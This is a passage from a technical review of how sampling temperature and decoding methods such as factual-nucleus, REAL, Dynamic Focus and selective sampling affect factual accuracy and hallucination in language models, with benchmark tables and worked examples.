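| Model | Complete recall, T = 0 (%) | Complete recall, T = 1 (%) | Failed recall, T = 0 (%) | Failed recall, T = 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 15.81 | 16.00 | 26.69 | 27.79 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 20.93 | 20.66 | 22.67 | 23.03 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.49 | 22.67 | 23.03 | 24.41 |
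| Gemma-4-31B | 11.33 | 11.79 | 30.44 | 29.52 |

Complete recall changed by at most 0.46 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Failed recall, which is closer to what most people would call an error, was slightly lower at temperature 0 in three of the four models and slightly higher in Gemma. It averaged 25.7% at temperature 0 and 26.2% at temperature 1 across the four models. If that half-point difference is real, it is small compared with the quarter of questions the models failed without any randomness.

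Other results in the same paper support the argument that models fail mainly because they never learned the fact. Within the Qwen3.5 family, failed recall fell from 81% in the model with 2 billion parameters to 8.5% in the one with 397 billion. Failed recall was also about 10 points lower when the number of web pages supporting the better-known account was one standard deviation higher. This is only a correlation, and Pan and colleagues counted pages in a public collection of web text because companies rarely disclose their training data.

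This experiment involved less randomness than "temperature 1" suggests, because the standard settings for the Qwen and Gemma models also included a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 20 or 64, which removed most of the unlikely tokens. Only GPT-OSS-120B sampled from its full distribution. It had the largest change in failed recall, but the change was only 1.4 points.

### Questions answered from documents

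The largest temperature test on newer models measured contextual faithfulness. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (March 2026), JV Roig of Kamiwaza AI tested 35 open-weight models with between 1 billion and 480 billion parameters, including members of the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM families. A program filled a database with made-up facts and then used templates to turn them into documents, so every question had a known answer that the models could not have learned in training.

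The documents came in sets of 32,000, 128,000 or 200,000 tokens. All 35 models took the test at the shortest length, 26 at the middle one and 11 at the longest. Roig ran each model eight times at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. There were three kinds of question:

- **Single-document questions** ask for a fact that one document contains.
- **Aggregation questions** require the model to combine several documents, for example by counting or adding.
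- **Trap questions** ask about people, things or details that the documents don't contain. The right response is to say so, and any specific answer counts as a fabrication.

Some models also ran on more than one type of hardware, which gave 90 combinations of model, length and hardware. The table shows how many of these did best at temperature 0 and how many at one of the three higher settings.

| Measure | Best at 0 | Best at 0.4, 0.7 or 1.0 |
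|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 54 | 36 |
| Single-document accuracy | 42 | 48 |
| Aggregation accuracy | 51 | 39 |
| Lowest fabrication | 42 | 48 |

Roig concludes that temperature 0 is usually best for accuracy, but that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models. The claim about fabrication is weaker than it sounds. The table counts combinations, so some models appear several times, and its right-hand column pools three settings against one. If temperature had no effect and all four settings were equally noisy, one of the higher settings would do best in about 75% of the 90 combinations, which is 67 or 68. For fabrication, a higher setting did best in only 48.

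That benchmark needs correcting, though, because eight runs at temperature 0 are nearly identical, so averaging them removes less noise than averaging eight varied runs. A setting with a noisier average comes out best more often and worst more often, so temperature 0 could win up to about half the time by luck alone. The fabrication counts are therefore compatible with no effect in either direction. The 54 wins for overall accuracy are weak evidence of a small advantage for temperature 0.

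The sizes of the differences are more informative than the number of wins. At 32,000 tokens, the median gap between a model's best and worst temperature was about 2 points of overall accuracy, while the gap between the best and worst models was 72 points. The worst model, a very small one that scored 25%, exaggerates the contrast somewhat, but even the ten best models were spread over 9 points. Document length also affected accuracy much more than temperature did. The 11 models tested at every length lost an average of 24 points between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens.

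The exceptions included Llama 3.2 3B, with a gap of 8.8 points between temperatures, and Llama 3.1 405B, with a gap of 7.9. These models are at opposite ends of the size range, so a large model isn't necessarily stable. On aggregation questions, the gap reached 10.6 points for Qwen 2.5 32B.

Temperature most clearly affected whether the model stopped at all. Roig counted the replies that reached the maximum length, which usually meant the model was stuck in a loop. Some of the most affected models are below.

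| Model and document length | Endless replies, T = 0 (%) | Endless replies, T = 1.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128,000 tokens | 14.05 | 2.05 |
| Qwen3 4B, 200,000 tokens | 13.29 | 8.44 |
| GLM 4.6, 200,000 tokens | 4.64 | 0.14 |
| GLM 4.7, 200,000 tokens | 2.59 | 0.05 |

For GLM 4.7, endless replies were 48 times as frequent at temperature 0 as at 1.0. The ratio is large because such replies almost never happened at 1.0, and the difference is only about one reply in forty. Llama 3.1 8B had a ratio of only 7, but far more of its replies were endless. At 32,000 tokens, most models had no endless replies at any temperature. So the loops that Holtzman and colleagues found in GPT-2 still occur in much newer models, but mainly when the input is very long.

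### Why accuracy and fabrication can move apart

A setting that makes a model more accurate does not necessarily make it fabricate less. The right response to a trap question is to decline to answer, and a model that is good at finding facts may still answer when it should decline. In Roig's results, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B answered 91% and 90% of single-document questions correctly, but GLM fabricated answers to 3% of trap questions and Llama to 50%.

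Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.85 on each of 80 ordinary questions. On each of 20 trap questions, where it should refuse to answer, it gives an invented answer a probability of 0.6 and a refusal 0.4. Greedy decoding gets all 80 ordinary questions right but invents an answer to all 20 trap questions, so its accuracy is 80%. Sampling at temperature 1 gets an average of 68 ordinary questions right and refuses 8 trap questions, so its accuracy is 76%. Sampling therefore lowers accuracy by 4 points but reduces the fabrication rate on trap questions from 100% to 60%.

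Sampling moves a model away from its most probable response, which helps when that response is wrong and hurts when it is right. A model that usually declines trap questions should therefore fabricate more at higher temperatures. For example, with 128,000 tokens of documents, DeepSeek V3.1's fabrication rate on one type of hardware rose from 7.7% at temperature 0 to 9.8% at 1.0. One model isn't enough to establish this explanation, but further tests could check whether the models that fabricate most at temperature 0 are the ones that benefit from sampling.

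A small experiment on résumés fits the same pattern. Indukuri and Agrawal (2026), in *Grounded Optimization*, had GPT-4.1-nano adapt 25 invented résumés to job advertisements. They used programs to count errors, such as software that the applicant had never used or that didn't exist at the time. Without safeguards, the model made 2.48 errors per résumé at temperature 0 and 1.80 at temperature 1.0. With instructions not to invent anything and automatic checks of the output, it made 0.12 at temperature 0 and 0.24 at temperature 1.0.

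A plausible explanation is that the advertisement makes the wrong term the most probable one, and the instructions reverse this. But the error counts are too small to support a firm conclusion. An increase from 0.12 to 0.24 means six errors instead of three, and the counts without safeguards varied so much between résumés that the drop may be due to chance.

### A similarity test on older models

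Arumugam, Nallaretnam and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models*, used a different measure of faithfulness. They gave models medical questions with the relevant text and broke each answer into simple statements of the form "subject, relation, object". They then scored, from 0 to 1, how closely these matched the statements in a reference answer and in the supplied text. The four models tested are much older than the paper, and each has about 7 billion parameters. The results below are for MesaQA, a set of consumer health questions.

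| Model | Match with reference, T = 0 | Match with reference, T = 1.0 | Match with supplied text, T = 0 | Match with supplied text, T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Gemma | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Mistral | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Falcon | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.52 |

Arumugam and colleagues reasonably describe most models as stable. Outside Falcon, the largest drop was 0.03, for Mistral on a second set of questions drawn from biomedical research. But across both question sets and both scores, the three stable models scored lower at temperature 1.0 than at 0 in 11 of 12 comparisons, which looks more like a small harm than no effect.

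Falcon's scores fell by 0.13, mostly between temperatures 0.3 and 1.0. Arumugam and colleagues describe the other three models as instruction-tuned and Falcon only as a baseline. If they used the base version of Falcon, the contrast would support the idea that further training makes models less sensitive to temperature. But Falcon was also the weakest of the four at temperature 0, and one model isn't enough to show which difference explains the drop. A lower score also doesn't always mean more errors, since an answer can differ from the reference and still be correct.

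### Where the effect stops being small

All these results concern temperatures up to 1.0. Renze and Guven also tested GPT-3.5 at higher temperatures. Its accuracy fell rapidly above 1.0 and reached zero at about 1.6, where the text was no longer coherent. *HalluDial* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar curve for faithfulness. Models replied in conversations using supplied knowledge, and a model trained to detect hallucinations judged each reply. As the temperature rose, the hallucination rate stayed low and stable at first, then increased sharply.

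Vocabulary size helps explain why the curve bends so suddenly. Suppose the right token has a probability of 99.9% at temperature 1. The remaining 0.1% could all belong to one other token, or it could be split equally among 50,000 other tokens.

| Temperature | Right token, one rival (%) | Right token, 50,000 rivals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 1.2 | 99.7 | 98.1 |
| 1.5 | 99.0 | 73.1 |
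| 2.0 | 96.9 | 12.4 |

A higher temperature raises each rival's probability relative to the right token's. This hardly matters with one rival, but with 50,000 the small increases add up, and the right token soon loses most of its probability. The effect also builds up over a text. In the right-hand column, the chance of getting 100 such tokens right in a row is 90% at temperature 1 but 15% at 1.2. Real models don't give all unlikely tokens the same probability, so the temperature at which the right token loses most of its probability will be different for them.

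How well truncation prevents this depends on the method. At temperature 2 in the same example, a top-k of 20 would leave only 19 other tokens and restore the right token's probability to 99.7%. Top-p sampling at 0.9 would raise it only to 14%, because it would have to keep tens of thousands of other tokens to reach a total probability of 0.9. We can therefore infer little about a system that uses top-k from a threshold measured without truncation.

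Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025) present the strongest evidence against the view that temperature is a minor cause of error, in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*. They tested five instruction-tuned models from 2024, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. For each model, they selected 1,000 questions that it answered correctly at temperature 0 from each of three datasets. They asked each question ten times at each temperature from 0.2 to 2.0, in steps of 0.2. They counted a fact as broken at the first temperature where fewer than half the answers were right.

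Accuracy fell steadily in every model as temperature rose. The two Llama models lost more than 60% of their accuracy in some cases, while GPT-4o-mini and the largest Qwen model lost less. Some facts were lost at low temperatures, while the models still answered others correctly at 2.0. Names of people were the most likely to go wrong, and numerical answers such as years were the least likely. Fastowski and colleagues suggest that this is because a name takes more tokens than a year, which leaves more chances for an error.

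The experiment kept only the questions that each model got right at temperature 0, so accuracy could only fall at higher temperatures. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 on one question and 0.49 on another, and a single wrong answer has the remaining probability each time. Greedy decoding gets only the first question right. Sampling at temperature 1 also gets one right on average. The selection would keep the first question, where sampling does worse than greedy decoding, and discard the second, where it does better. The experiment shows that models can get many facts they "know" at temperature 0 wrong at higher temperatures, but it can't show how much a higher temperature reduces accuracy overall.

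Both findings can also be true because many individual answers can change while average accuracy barely moves. On two of the ten subject exams Renze and Guven used, GPT-3.5's accuracy on individual problems differed significantly between temperature 0 and higher settings, although its average stayed about the same. Temperature can therefore affect whether someone who asks a question once gets the right answer, even if it barely changes the number of errors across a thousand users.

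### How far "minor" applies

The evidence supports the view that sampling is a minor cause of error when instruction-tuned and reasoning models answer multiple-choice or short factual questions, from memory or documents, at temperatures between 0 and 1.0. Under these conditions, changing the temperature usually changes average accuracy by no more than about 2 points. For a few models the change was around 8 points, so developers who need accuracy to within a few points should test the model they plan to use. Above 1.0, sampling is no longer a minor cause of error unless a strict cutoff, such as a small top-k, removes the unlikely tokens.

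Almost all the recent evidence comes from open-weight models, partly because several of the newest commercial models don't let users change the temperature. It also comes from short answers. The additional error in Pan and colleagues' test averaged half a percentage point per fact, which would be negligible in a quiz, but such small risks add up in a long text.

Lee and colleagues also used long texts when they found their much larger difference, but they tested base models and counted some off-topic text as errors. The length, the models or the scoring could explain why their result differs from the newer ones. Separating these explanations would require running the same long-form test at several temperatures on a base model and its instruction-tuned version.

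## The view that the harm depends on where the randomness falls

According to a third view, the harm depends mostly on which tokens the randomness affects, which an accuracy figure for a whole set of answers doesn't show. In the sentence "Marie Curie, the celebrated physicist, was born in Warsaw", replacing "celebrated" with "famous" would keep the sentence true, but almost any replacement for "Warsaw" would make it false. A single temperature or p applies to both words, so a setting high enough to vary the description also makes an error in the birthplace more likely.

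On this view, lowering the randomness only at the tokens that carry facts could keep most of the variety of sampling and most of the accuracy of greedy decoding. But it is hard to tell whether a token will carry a fact before choosing it. The probabilities alone aren't enough, since three candidate adjectives can have the same probabilities as three candidate birth years.

### How much one token can change

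In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) tested whether single tokens determine what a model ends up claiming. They took 30 questions or story openings from each of seven tasks and had GPT-3.5 write one base text for each prompt. At every token of that text, they tried each alternative with a probability of at least 5%, generated 30 continuations from it, and recorded the final answers.

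The correct answer to one question was the actress Robin Tunney. For the first 33 tokens of the greedy text, she was also the most likely final answer. When naming the American actress born on 19 June 1972, the model then wrote "Mia". From there, the continuations settled on Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. With "Robin" at the same position, the outcome would have been completely different. One token decided the answer, but that token was the most likely one, so some randomness at that point would have helped.

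A statistical test found at least one such turning point, an abrupt change in the likely outcome, in 27% to 43% of the mathematics and knowledge questions, in 7% of the stories, and in none of the coin-flip puzzles. The rate was highest, at 63%, in a puzzle about joining the last letters of names.

A punctuation mark or an ordinary word can determine a model's answer. In one arithmetic problem, the most likely final answer was $3,528 or $504 depending on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by". *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes three similar cases in a small Llama 3.2 model, where a comma, a full stop or an opening "The" led to a solution that left out part of the problem. Greedy decoding chose that token in all three cases. Protecting only the tokens that look factual from randomness would therefore miss some that matter for reasoning.

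### Factual-nucleus sampling

Lee and colleagues proposed the earliest and simplest of the methods discussed here. They assume that randomness does more harm late in a sentence than early. The words "Samuel Witwer's father is" don't yet claim anything, so they can't be false, but once they are on the page, few continuations are true. Factual-nucleus sampling therefore shrinks p as the sentence goes on:

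p_t = max(ω, p × λ^(t−1))

Here t is the token's position in the sentence, p is the starting value, λ (lambda) is the factor by which p shrinks at each token, and ω (omega) is a lower bound. After a full stop, t goes back to 1 and p returns to its starting value. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the values are:

| Token in the sentence | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 12 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
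| p_t | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

Without the bound, p would be 0.28 at the twelfth token and would keep falling. The bound keeps p at 0.3, where top-p sampling considers only the most likely token if its probability is at least 0.3. From the twelfth token on, the method is therefore the same as greedy decoding except when every token's probability is below 0.3.

Lee and colleagues tested each part of the method on their 1.3-billion-parameter model, measuring named-entity error and entailment ratio with their FactualityPrompts test. The table below shows the results for factual prompts. The rows with decay use p = 0.9 and λ = 0.9.

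| Decoding | Entity error (%) | Entailment (%) | Diversity | Repetition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p 0.9 | 52.4 | 2.9 | 0.88 | 0.2 |
| Greedy | 39.9 | 12.9 | 0.05 | 33.1 |
| Decay only | 41.1 | 10.8 | 0.43 | 30.7 |
| Decay and reset | 41.5 | 10.3 | 0.52 | 10.3 |
| Decay, reset and bound of 0.3 | 42.1 | 10.1 | 0.55 | 7.1 |
| Decay, reset and bound of 0.7 | 46.2 | 5.0 | 0.78 | 1.2 |

With the bound at 0.3, the method reduces entity error relative to top-p sampling by about four fifths as much as greedy decoding does. It ends 7.1% of texts in a loop, compared with 33.1% for greedy decoding. Diversity rises from 0.05 with greedy decoding to 0.55, but this overstates the gain because greedy decoding can't score much above 0.1 on this measure. Top-p sampling still produces more varied text with far fewer loops.

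The reset gives the best evidence that the harm depends on where the randomness falls, because randomness at the start of a sentence seems to reduce accuracy very little. Without the reset, p shrinks towards zero and stays there, so the rest of the text is effectively greedy. Adding the reset brings randomness back at the start of each sentence, which cut repetition by two thirds and raised entity error by only 0.4 points. With a faster decay (λ = 0.5), only the first few tokens of each sentence are random, and the reset cut repetition from 33.1% to 17.8% while entity error fell slightly, from 39.9% to 39.3%.

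The method might still work merely because its average p is lower. To address this, Lee and colleagues ran ordinary top-p sampling with p set to values from 0.9 down to 0.3. At the same level of diversity or repetition, factual-nucleus sampling always had the lower entity error. Chang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *REAL Sampling*, tried the same default settings on Pythia 6.9B, another base model, and also found an advantage over top-p when diversity was low. Neither team tried the reverse schedule, with a small p at the start of the sentence and a large one at the end, which would test the assumption about position more directly.

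Factual-nucleus sampling also helped after Lee and colleagues trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model further on Wikipedia. It reduced entity error from 31.6% with top-p to 23.6%, but raised repetition from 1.4% to 14.4%.

### Position is only a proxy

The method depends on where a fact is in the sentence, and a writer can put the same fact almost anywhere. Suppose that the model gives 1961 a probability of 0.5, 1962 a probability of 0.3 and 1960 a probability of 0.2, and that each word and comma is one token.

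| Sentence | Position of the year | p_t | Chance of the right year (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 1961, Barack Obama was born | 2 | 0.81 | 50 |
| Barack Obama was born in 1961 | 6 | 0.53 | 62.5 |
| Barack Obama, the 44th US president, was born in 1961 | 12 | 0.30 | 100 |

In the first sentence, the top two years add up to 0.8, just short of the 0.81 threshold, so all three can still be sampled and the method gives no protection. An adjective that came twelfth in a sentence would get full protection without needing it. The reset can also happen in the wrong place, because Lee and colleagues detect a new sentence by checking whether the previous token was a full stop. The full stop in "George W. Bush" could therefore set p back to 0.9 just before the surname.

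On average, though, the assumption holds up well, at least in English biographies. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, split 157 biographies written by ChatGPT into 18,785 short units, such as "March 9, 1941", and labelled each unit as hallucinated or not. The hallucination rate was 9% in the first six words of a sentence, 25% in the middle, and 36% in the last six words.

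The error rate also varied by kind of word. It was 36% for numbers and 31% for proper nouns, but 12% for prepositions and similar words. The rate for personal names was only 13%, probably because each prompt already named the person. Position helps predict which words are wrong, but most words were correct even at the end of a sentence, and a method that could recognise numbers and place names would not have to rely on position alone.

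Randomness doesn't necessarily do more harm at the end of a sentence just because more errors occur there. Yeh and colleagues also found that models become overconfident as a sentence goes on. If a model gives a false ending a very high probability, shrinking p won't prevent the error.

Chang and colleagues point out that the assumption that early randomness does less harm may fail in some languages and in computer code. *Control the Temperature* (Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work which found that the difficult tokens in code tend to come at the beginning of a block. In code, factual-nucleus sampling would therefore allow the most randomness where it is most dangerous. Delayed beam search, which samples the opening tokens and uses beam search for the rest, relies on a similar assumption.

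### Why uncertainty alone is not enough

An obvious alternative to position is the model's own uncertainty, usually measured as entropy:

H = −Σ p(i) log p(i)

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. With natural logarithms, the three years above have an entropy of 1.03, and so do three adjectives with the same probabilities.

Yeh and colleagues tested how well entropy picks out hallucinated units in biographies written by ChatGPT. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated unit gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With Llama 3 8B computing the scores, entropy reached 0.57, as did the probability of the chosen token. The best method tested reached 0.78. It counts only names and other keywords, and raises a token's score if the model attends to earlier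 doubtful words. These scores came from models other than ChatGPT, and a model's entropy may be better at detecting its own errors than another model's.

Evidence from reasoning tasks supports the same conclusion. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) found that high entropy wrongly flags positions where the options mean nearly the same thing, such as "company" and "company's". It recommends substituting tokens and checking whether the rest of the solution changes. *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding* (2026) trained a small add-on model to choose one of four temperatures at each token. With this add-on, the language model solved more than 80% of problems at the first attempt. When the add-on was given only the entropy as input, the figure was 72%, about the same as with a fixed temperature.

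In some settings, models are less certain at the tokens that matter most. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) studied models that add numbers longer than those in their training data. A few tokens decided whether the sum was right, and the models were much less certain at those tokens than elsewhere. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) used a model's confidence to choose where to branch into alternative solutions to competition mathematics problems. On one set of problems, 83% of the branching points fell inside or right after a key step. Mathematical notation has few synonyms, which may be why uncertainty is a better indicator of important tokens there than in prose.

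### REAL sampling: more uncertain than it should be

Chang and colleagues try to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Uncertainty about who wrote a film's screenplay is a flaw in the model, because the film has only one or a few credited writers. Even a perfect model would be uncertain about how to begin the next sentence, because that uncertainty comes from the task. REAL sampling estimates how uncertain a perfect model would be and lowers p only when the actual model is more uncertain than that.

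Chang and colleagues made the estimate by comparing seven models from the Pythia family, which share the same training text and range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. On average, the larger models had lower entropy. Entropy should keep falling as models grow if a question has one right answer, but level off early if many words would fit. Extending the curve of entropy against model size to an infinitely large model gives an estimate of the uncertainty that would remain at any size.

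Running seven models at every step would be slow, so Chang and colleagues trained a model with 70 million parameters to read the preceding text and predict the whole curve. The predicted entropy for the actual model minus the predicted entropy for the infinite one gives the excess uncertainty, d. The threshold for top-p sampling is then

p = exp(−d / T)

Here, T controls how strict the method is and is separate from the sampling temperature. For the three adjectives, a perfect model would be just as unsure, so d is 0, p is 1, and all three can be sampled. For the three years, a perfect model would have an entropy of 0, so d is 1.03. With T = 1, p is 0.36 and only the top year can be sampled. Raising T to 2 raises p to 0.60, which allows the second year as well.

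Chang and colleagues prove that with T = 1 the method excludes every false token if the estimate of d is exact and the model's top tokens are the true ones, in the right proportions. The second condition assumes that the model doesn't make the confident errors that appear in greedy decoding. If the model wrongly ranked 1962 first, a strict threshold would produce 1962 every time.

REAL sampling also helps little when the model has learned nothing. If 365 birthdays are equally likely, d is about 5.9, and with T = 1 it keeps only one date, so the answers become consistent but no more accurate. *p-less Sampling* (2025) does the opposite and admits more tokens as entropy rises, so it would keep all 365 dates. It would be wrong just as often, but a user who asked several times would see the date change, whereas REAL sampling would give the same date each time.

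When Pythia 6.9B generated text for FactualityPrompts, REAL sampling was more factual than top-p sampling and the other truncation methods at equal diversity. The gain was usually largest where diversity was low. The results got worse when Chang and colleagues removed the estimate for the infinite model and used only predicted entropy, and worse still when p depended on the model's actual entropy. The gain therefore seems to depend partly on separating excess uncertainty from plain uncertainty.

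Human judges saw a smaller effect. Two workers fact-checked sentences generated from each of 100 factual prompts. The table compares REAL sampling with top-p at 0.6, a setting chosen for its similar diversity. It also includes contrastive decoding, which prefers tokens to which a large model gives a much higher probability than a small model does.

| Comparison, factuality only | Wins (%) | Ties (%) | Losses (%) |
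|---|---|---|---|
| REAL against top-p | 26 | 53.5 | 20.5 |
| Contrastive decoding against top-p | 31 | 49.5 | 19.5 |
| REAL with contrastive decoding against top-p | 35.5 | 43 | 21.5 |

Only the combination in the last row had a statistically significant advantage in factuality, though REAL sampling alone won significantly more often on overall quality. The test used T = 2 for REAL sampling alone and T = 1.5 for the combination, but the proof that all false tokens are excluded holds only at T = 1.

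Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the small model can't store how many screenwriters each film has. But it can learn that many words may begin a clause, while a name has to be specific. In one example, it predicts a high risk at "New", the first token of a name. Its prediction is thus partly a more refined version of sentence position, and it reflects which kinds of token tend to be risky more than whether the model generating the text has learned the fact in question.

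Chang and colleagues also tested the signal as a detector of false statements. They had a program pick the one true sentence out of four, first using only the probability Pythia 6.9B assigned to each sentence, and then using the excess uncertainty as well. Accuracy on the Wikipedia sentences rose from 37.4% to 39.3%. On another dataset, where the task is to judge whether a phrase is hallucinated, it fell from 52.8% to 52.1%. The average score across all their detection tests rose from 0.444 to 0.454, so the signal contains a little information about factual errors.

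### Dynamic Focus Decoding: reading the layers

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and normally only the last one produces probabilities for the next token. In *Odysseus Navigates the Sirens' Song*, Luo, Song and colleagues (2025) also apply the model's final output step to each earlier layer, which gives the probabilities the model would have produced had it stopped there. For grammatical words, the predictions from early layers often match the final one, but for a name such as "Isaac Newton", the prediction keeps changing until the top layers. Other research suggests that models store much of their factual knowledge in those top layers.

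Dynamic Focus Decoding turns this difference into a temperature. At each step it computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the last layer and each earlier one. The average over the layers is the "knowledge-awareness" of the step, KA_t. The temperature is then

T_t = T₀ × e^(ln(1/2) × KA_t / σ)

The temperature halves each time KA_t rises by σ (sigma). T₀ is set so that a step with average knowledge-awareness gets a temperature of 1. For example, if the average and σ were both 5, T₀ would be 2. A step with a KA_t of 10 would then get a temperature of 0.5, and a step with a KA_t of 2.5 would get 1.41. Steps with below-average knowledge-awareness are therefore more random than at a temperature of 1, which is how the method can increase diversity.

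Luo and colleagues tested the method with Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They counted an answer as correct only if it was both true and informative, so "I don't know" did not count. In the table, a higher share of distinct word pairs means more varied text, and a lower overlap score means that different answers to a question share less wording.

| Decoding | True and informative (%) | Distinct word pairs (%) | Overlap between answers |
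|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p 0.9 | 40.3 | 82.4 | 16.7 |
| Top-p 0.9 with Dynamic Focus | 44.2 | 88.0 | 10.7 |
| Top-k 10 | 41.0 | 82.5 | 16.6 |
| Top-k 10 with Dynamic Focus | 44.6 | 86.7 | 11.3 |

Accuracy and diversity rose together, which no single fixed temperature would be expected to achieve. Both also rose on StrategyQA, whose questions require several steps of reasoning, and accuracy there with top-p went from 65.4% to 68.6%. The same happened with Llama models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The method increased the computation required by only a few percent.

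The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because Luo and colleagues searched for the best σ on separate validation questions but kept the main baselines at a temperature of 1.0. They also found improvements on TruthfulQA at temperatures of 0.8 and 1.2. They report no results for greedy decoding, so it is unclear whether the method would help a user who wants only accuracy.

They also measured the gain on longer texts. The model continued Wikipedia articles for up to 256 tokens, and an automatic score called FactScore measured how many of its individual claims had support.

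| Decoding, Wikipedia articles | FactScore | Distinct words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no cut | 42.8 | 63.0 |
| Temperature 1 with Dynamic Focus | 45.1 | 64.8 |
| Top-k 10 | 53.5 | 49.0 |
| Top-k 10 with Dynamic Focus | 55.5 | 49.7 |

Dynamic Focus added about 2 points in both cases, and keeping only the ten most probable tokens added almost 11. Unlike Dynamic Focus, this older method also made the text much less varied, but it would still be the better choice for someone who mainly wants fewer false claims in a long text.

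The signal is more closely related to knowledge than entropy is, since it measures how much the later layers contribute to a prediction. But it marks facts imperfectly. Luo and colleagues introduce it with an answer about Newton, where the divergence is slightly higher for "of" in "laws of motion" than for "England" at nearly every layer shown. Lowering the temperature at "of" does no harm, because hardly any other word fits.

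A high score means that the model is drawing on what it learned, whether or not that is true. A popular misconception may well come from the same layers, and a lower temperature would then make the model repeat it more reliably. Luo and colleagues accept that their method can't correct errors the model picked up from its training data. The score also doesn't depend on any document the user supplied, so methods that compare a model's output with and without a source are better suited to judging faithfulness to that source.

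### Selective sampling: measuring the damage

Troshin and colleagues start from the harm itself. They define the sampling risk at a position as the accuracy of continuing greedily from there, minus the expected accuracy of sampling one token and then continuing greedily. If x is the text so far, v is the sampled token, and R is 1 when the final answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, then

risk(x) = R(x) − E[R(x, v)]

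One of their examples is a shopping problem with a correct total of 115. The model has calculated that two thirds of 30 is 20 and is about to write the price of a pair of football boots. It gives 20 a probability of 0.68 and 30 a probability of 0.32. Writing 20 leads to the correct total, while writing 30 leads to 105. The risk of sampling at temperature 1 is therefore 1 − 0.68, or 0.32. At a position where every likely token led to 115, the risk would be zero, even if the model spread its probability over many different wordings.

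Measuring this risk requires many extra continuations and a known answer, so it can't be done while a user waits. Troshin and colleagues measured it in advance on training problems, trying eight candidate tokens at each position, and trained a simple classifier to predict it from the model's internal activity. During generation, the program picks the most probable token when the classifier predicts high risk. Otherwise it samples at a high temperature with min-p, which removes any token less than a tenth as likely as the most probable one.

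Troshin and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on three sets of school-level mathematics problems, with 25 solutions per problem. They plotted accuracy against the diversity of the correct solutions at many temperatures and measured the area under the curve, where a larger area means a better trade-off between accuracy and diversity.

| Decoding | GSM8K | GSM-Symbolic | Minerva Prealgebra |
|---|---|---|---|
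| Top-p | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Temperature adjusted by entropy | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Min-p | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Selective sampling | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.30 |

Selective sampling did best on all three. At temperature 1, it used greedy decoding for about 2% of tokens on GSM8K and 37% on Minerva, so the share of risky positions seems to depend heavily on the kind of problem. At temperatures of 0.5 and below, its advantage over min-p was small, which fits the finding that instruction-tuned models lose little accuracy at low temperatures.

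Of these methods, this one uses the signal closest to actual risk, because its labels come from whether answers were right or wrong. The entropy-based methods did worse in the same tests, including one that switched between greedy and random choice at a fixed entropy. But the classifier learned the risk of getting a calculation wrong. A wrong digit usually ruins the final answer, which a program can check, whereas a biography with a wrong birthplace can be correct everywhere else and has no single final answer to check.

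The closest thing to a factual test was a small experiment with multiple-choice questions in law, philosophy, history and psychology. Selective sampling had a slightly better trade-off than min-p and lost less accuracy at high temperatures. The model reasoned before choosing an option, so the questions tested reasoning as well as recall. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the classifier can detect a risky name in free text.

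The classifier is also limited because its training data included only problems that greedy decoding solved. It therefore learned where randomness can make a right answer wrong, but had no examples of randomness correcting a wrong one. In a case like Mia Sara's, forcing the greedy choice would make the error certain.

Some of the risk could also be predicted from the text alone. A second classifier, which used only the last ten tokens and none of the model's later processing, identified risky positions on Minerva with 79% accuracy, compared with 85% for the main classifier. It also improved slightly on min-p at temperatures up to 2. Presumably it learned patterns such as when a result is about to appear, much as the small model in REAL sampling learned where names begin.

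### Aiming at factual errors directly

Controlling randomness for facts still requires a signal trained on true and false statements in ordinary prose. Detectors of this kind already exist. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) describes probes, small classifiers that give each token a hallucination score, and a procedure for labelling names and similar details as supported or hallucinated. A decoder could in principle use such a score to set the temperature.

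Detecting a false detail is most useful to a decoder at the detail's first token, since the rest of a name usually follows from it. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, found that this first token is far easier to detect than the ones after it. They studied text that models wrote from supplied documents, so the result may not apply to facts recalled from memory.

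Detection remains imperfect even with much larger models. *Enoki* (2026) compares detectors on the ChatGPT biographies that Yeh and colleagues labelled. The best one, which uses GPT-OSS-120B to extract separate claims from a text before checking them, had an AUROC of 0.80. GPT-5.2 with only a prompt had 0.78.

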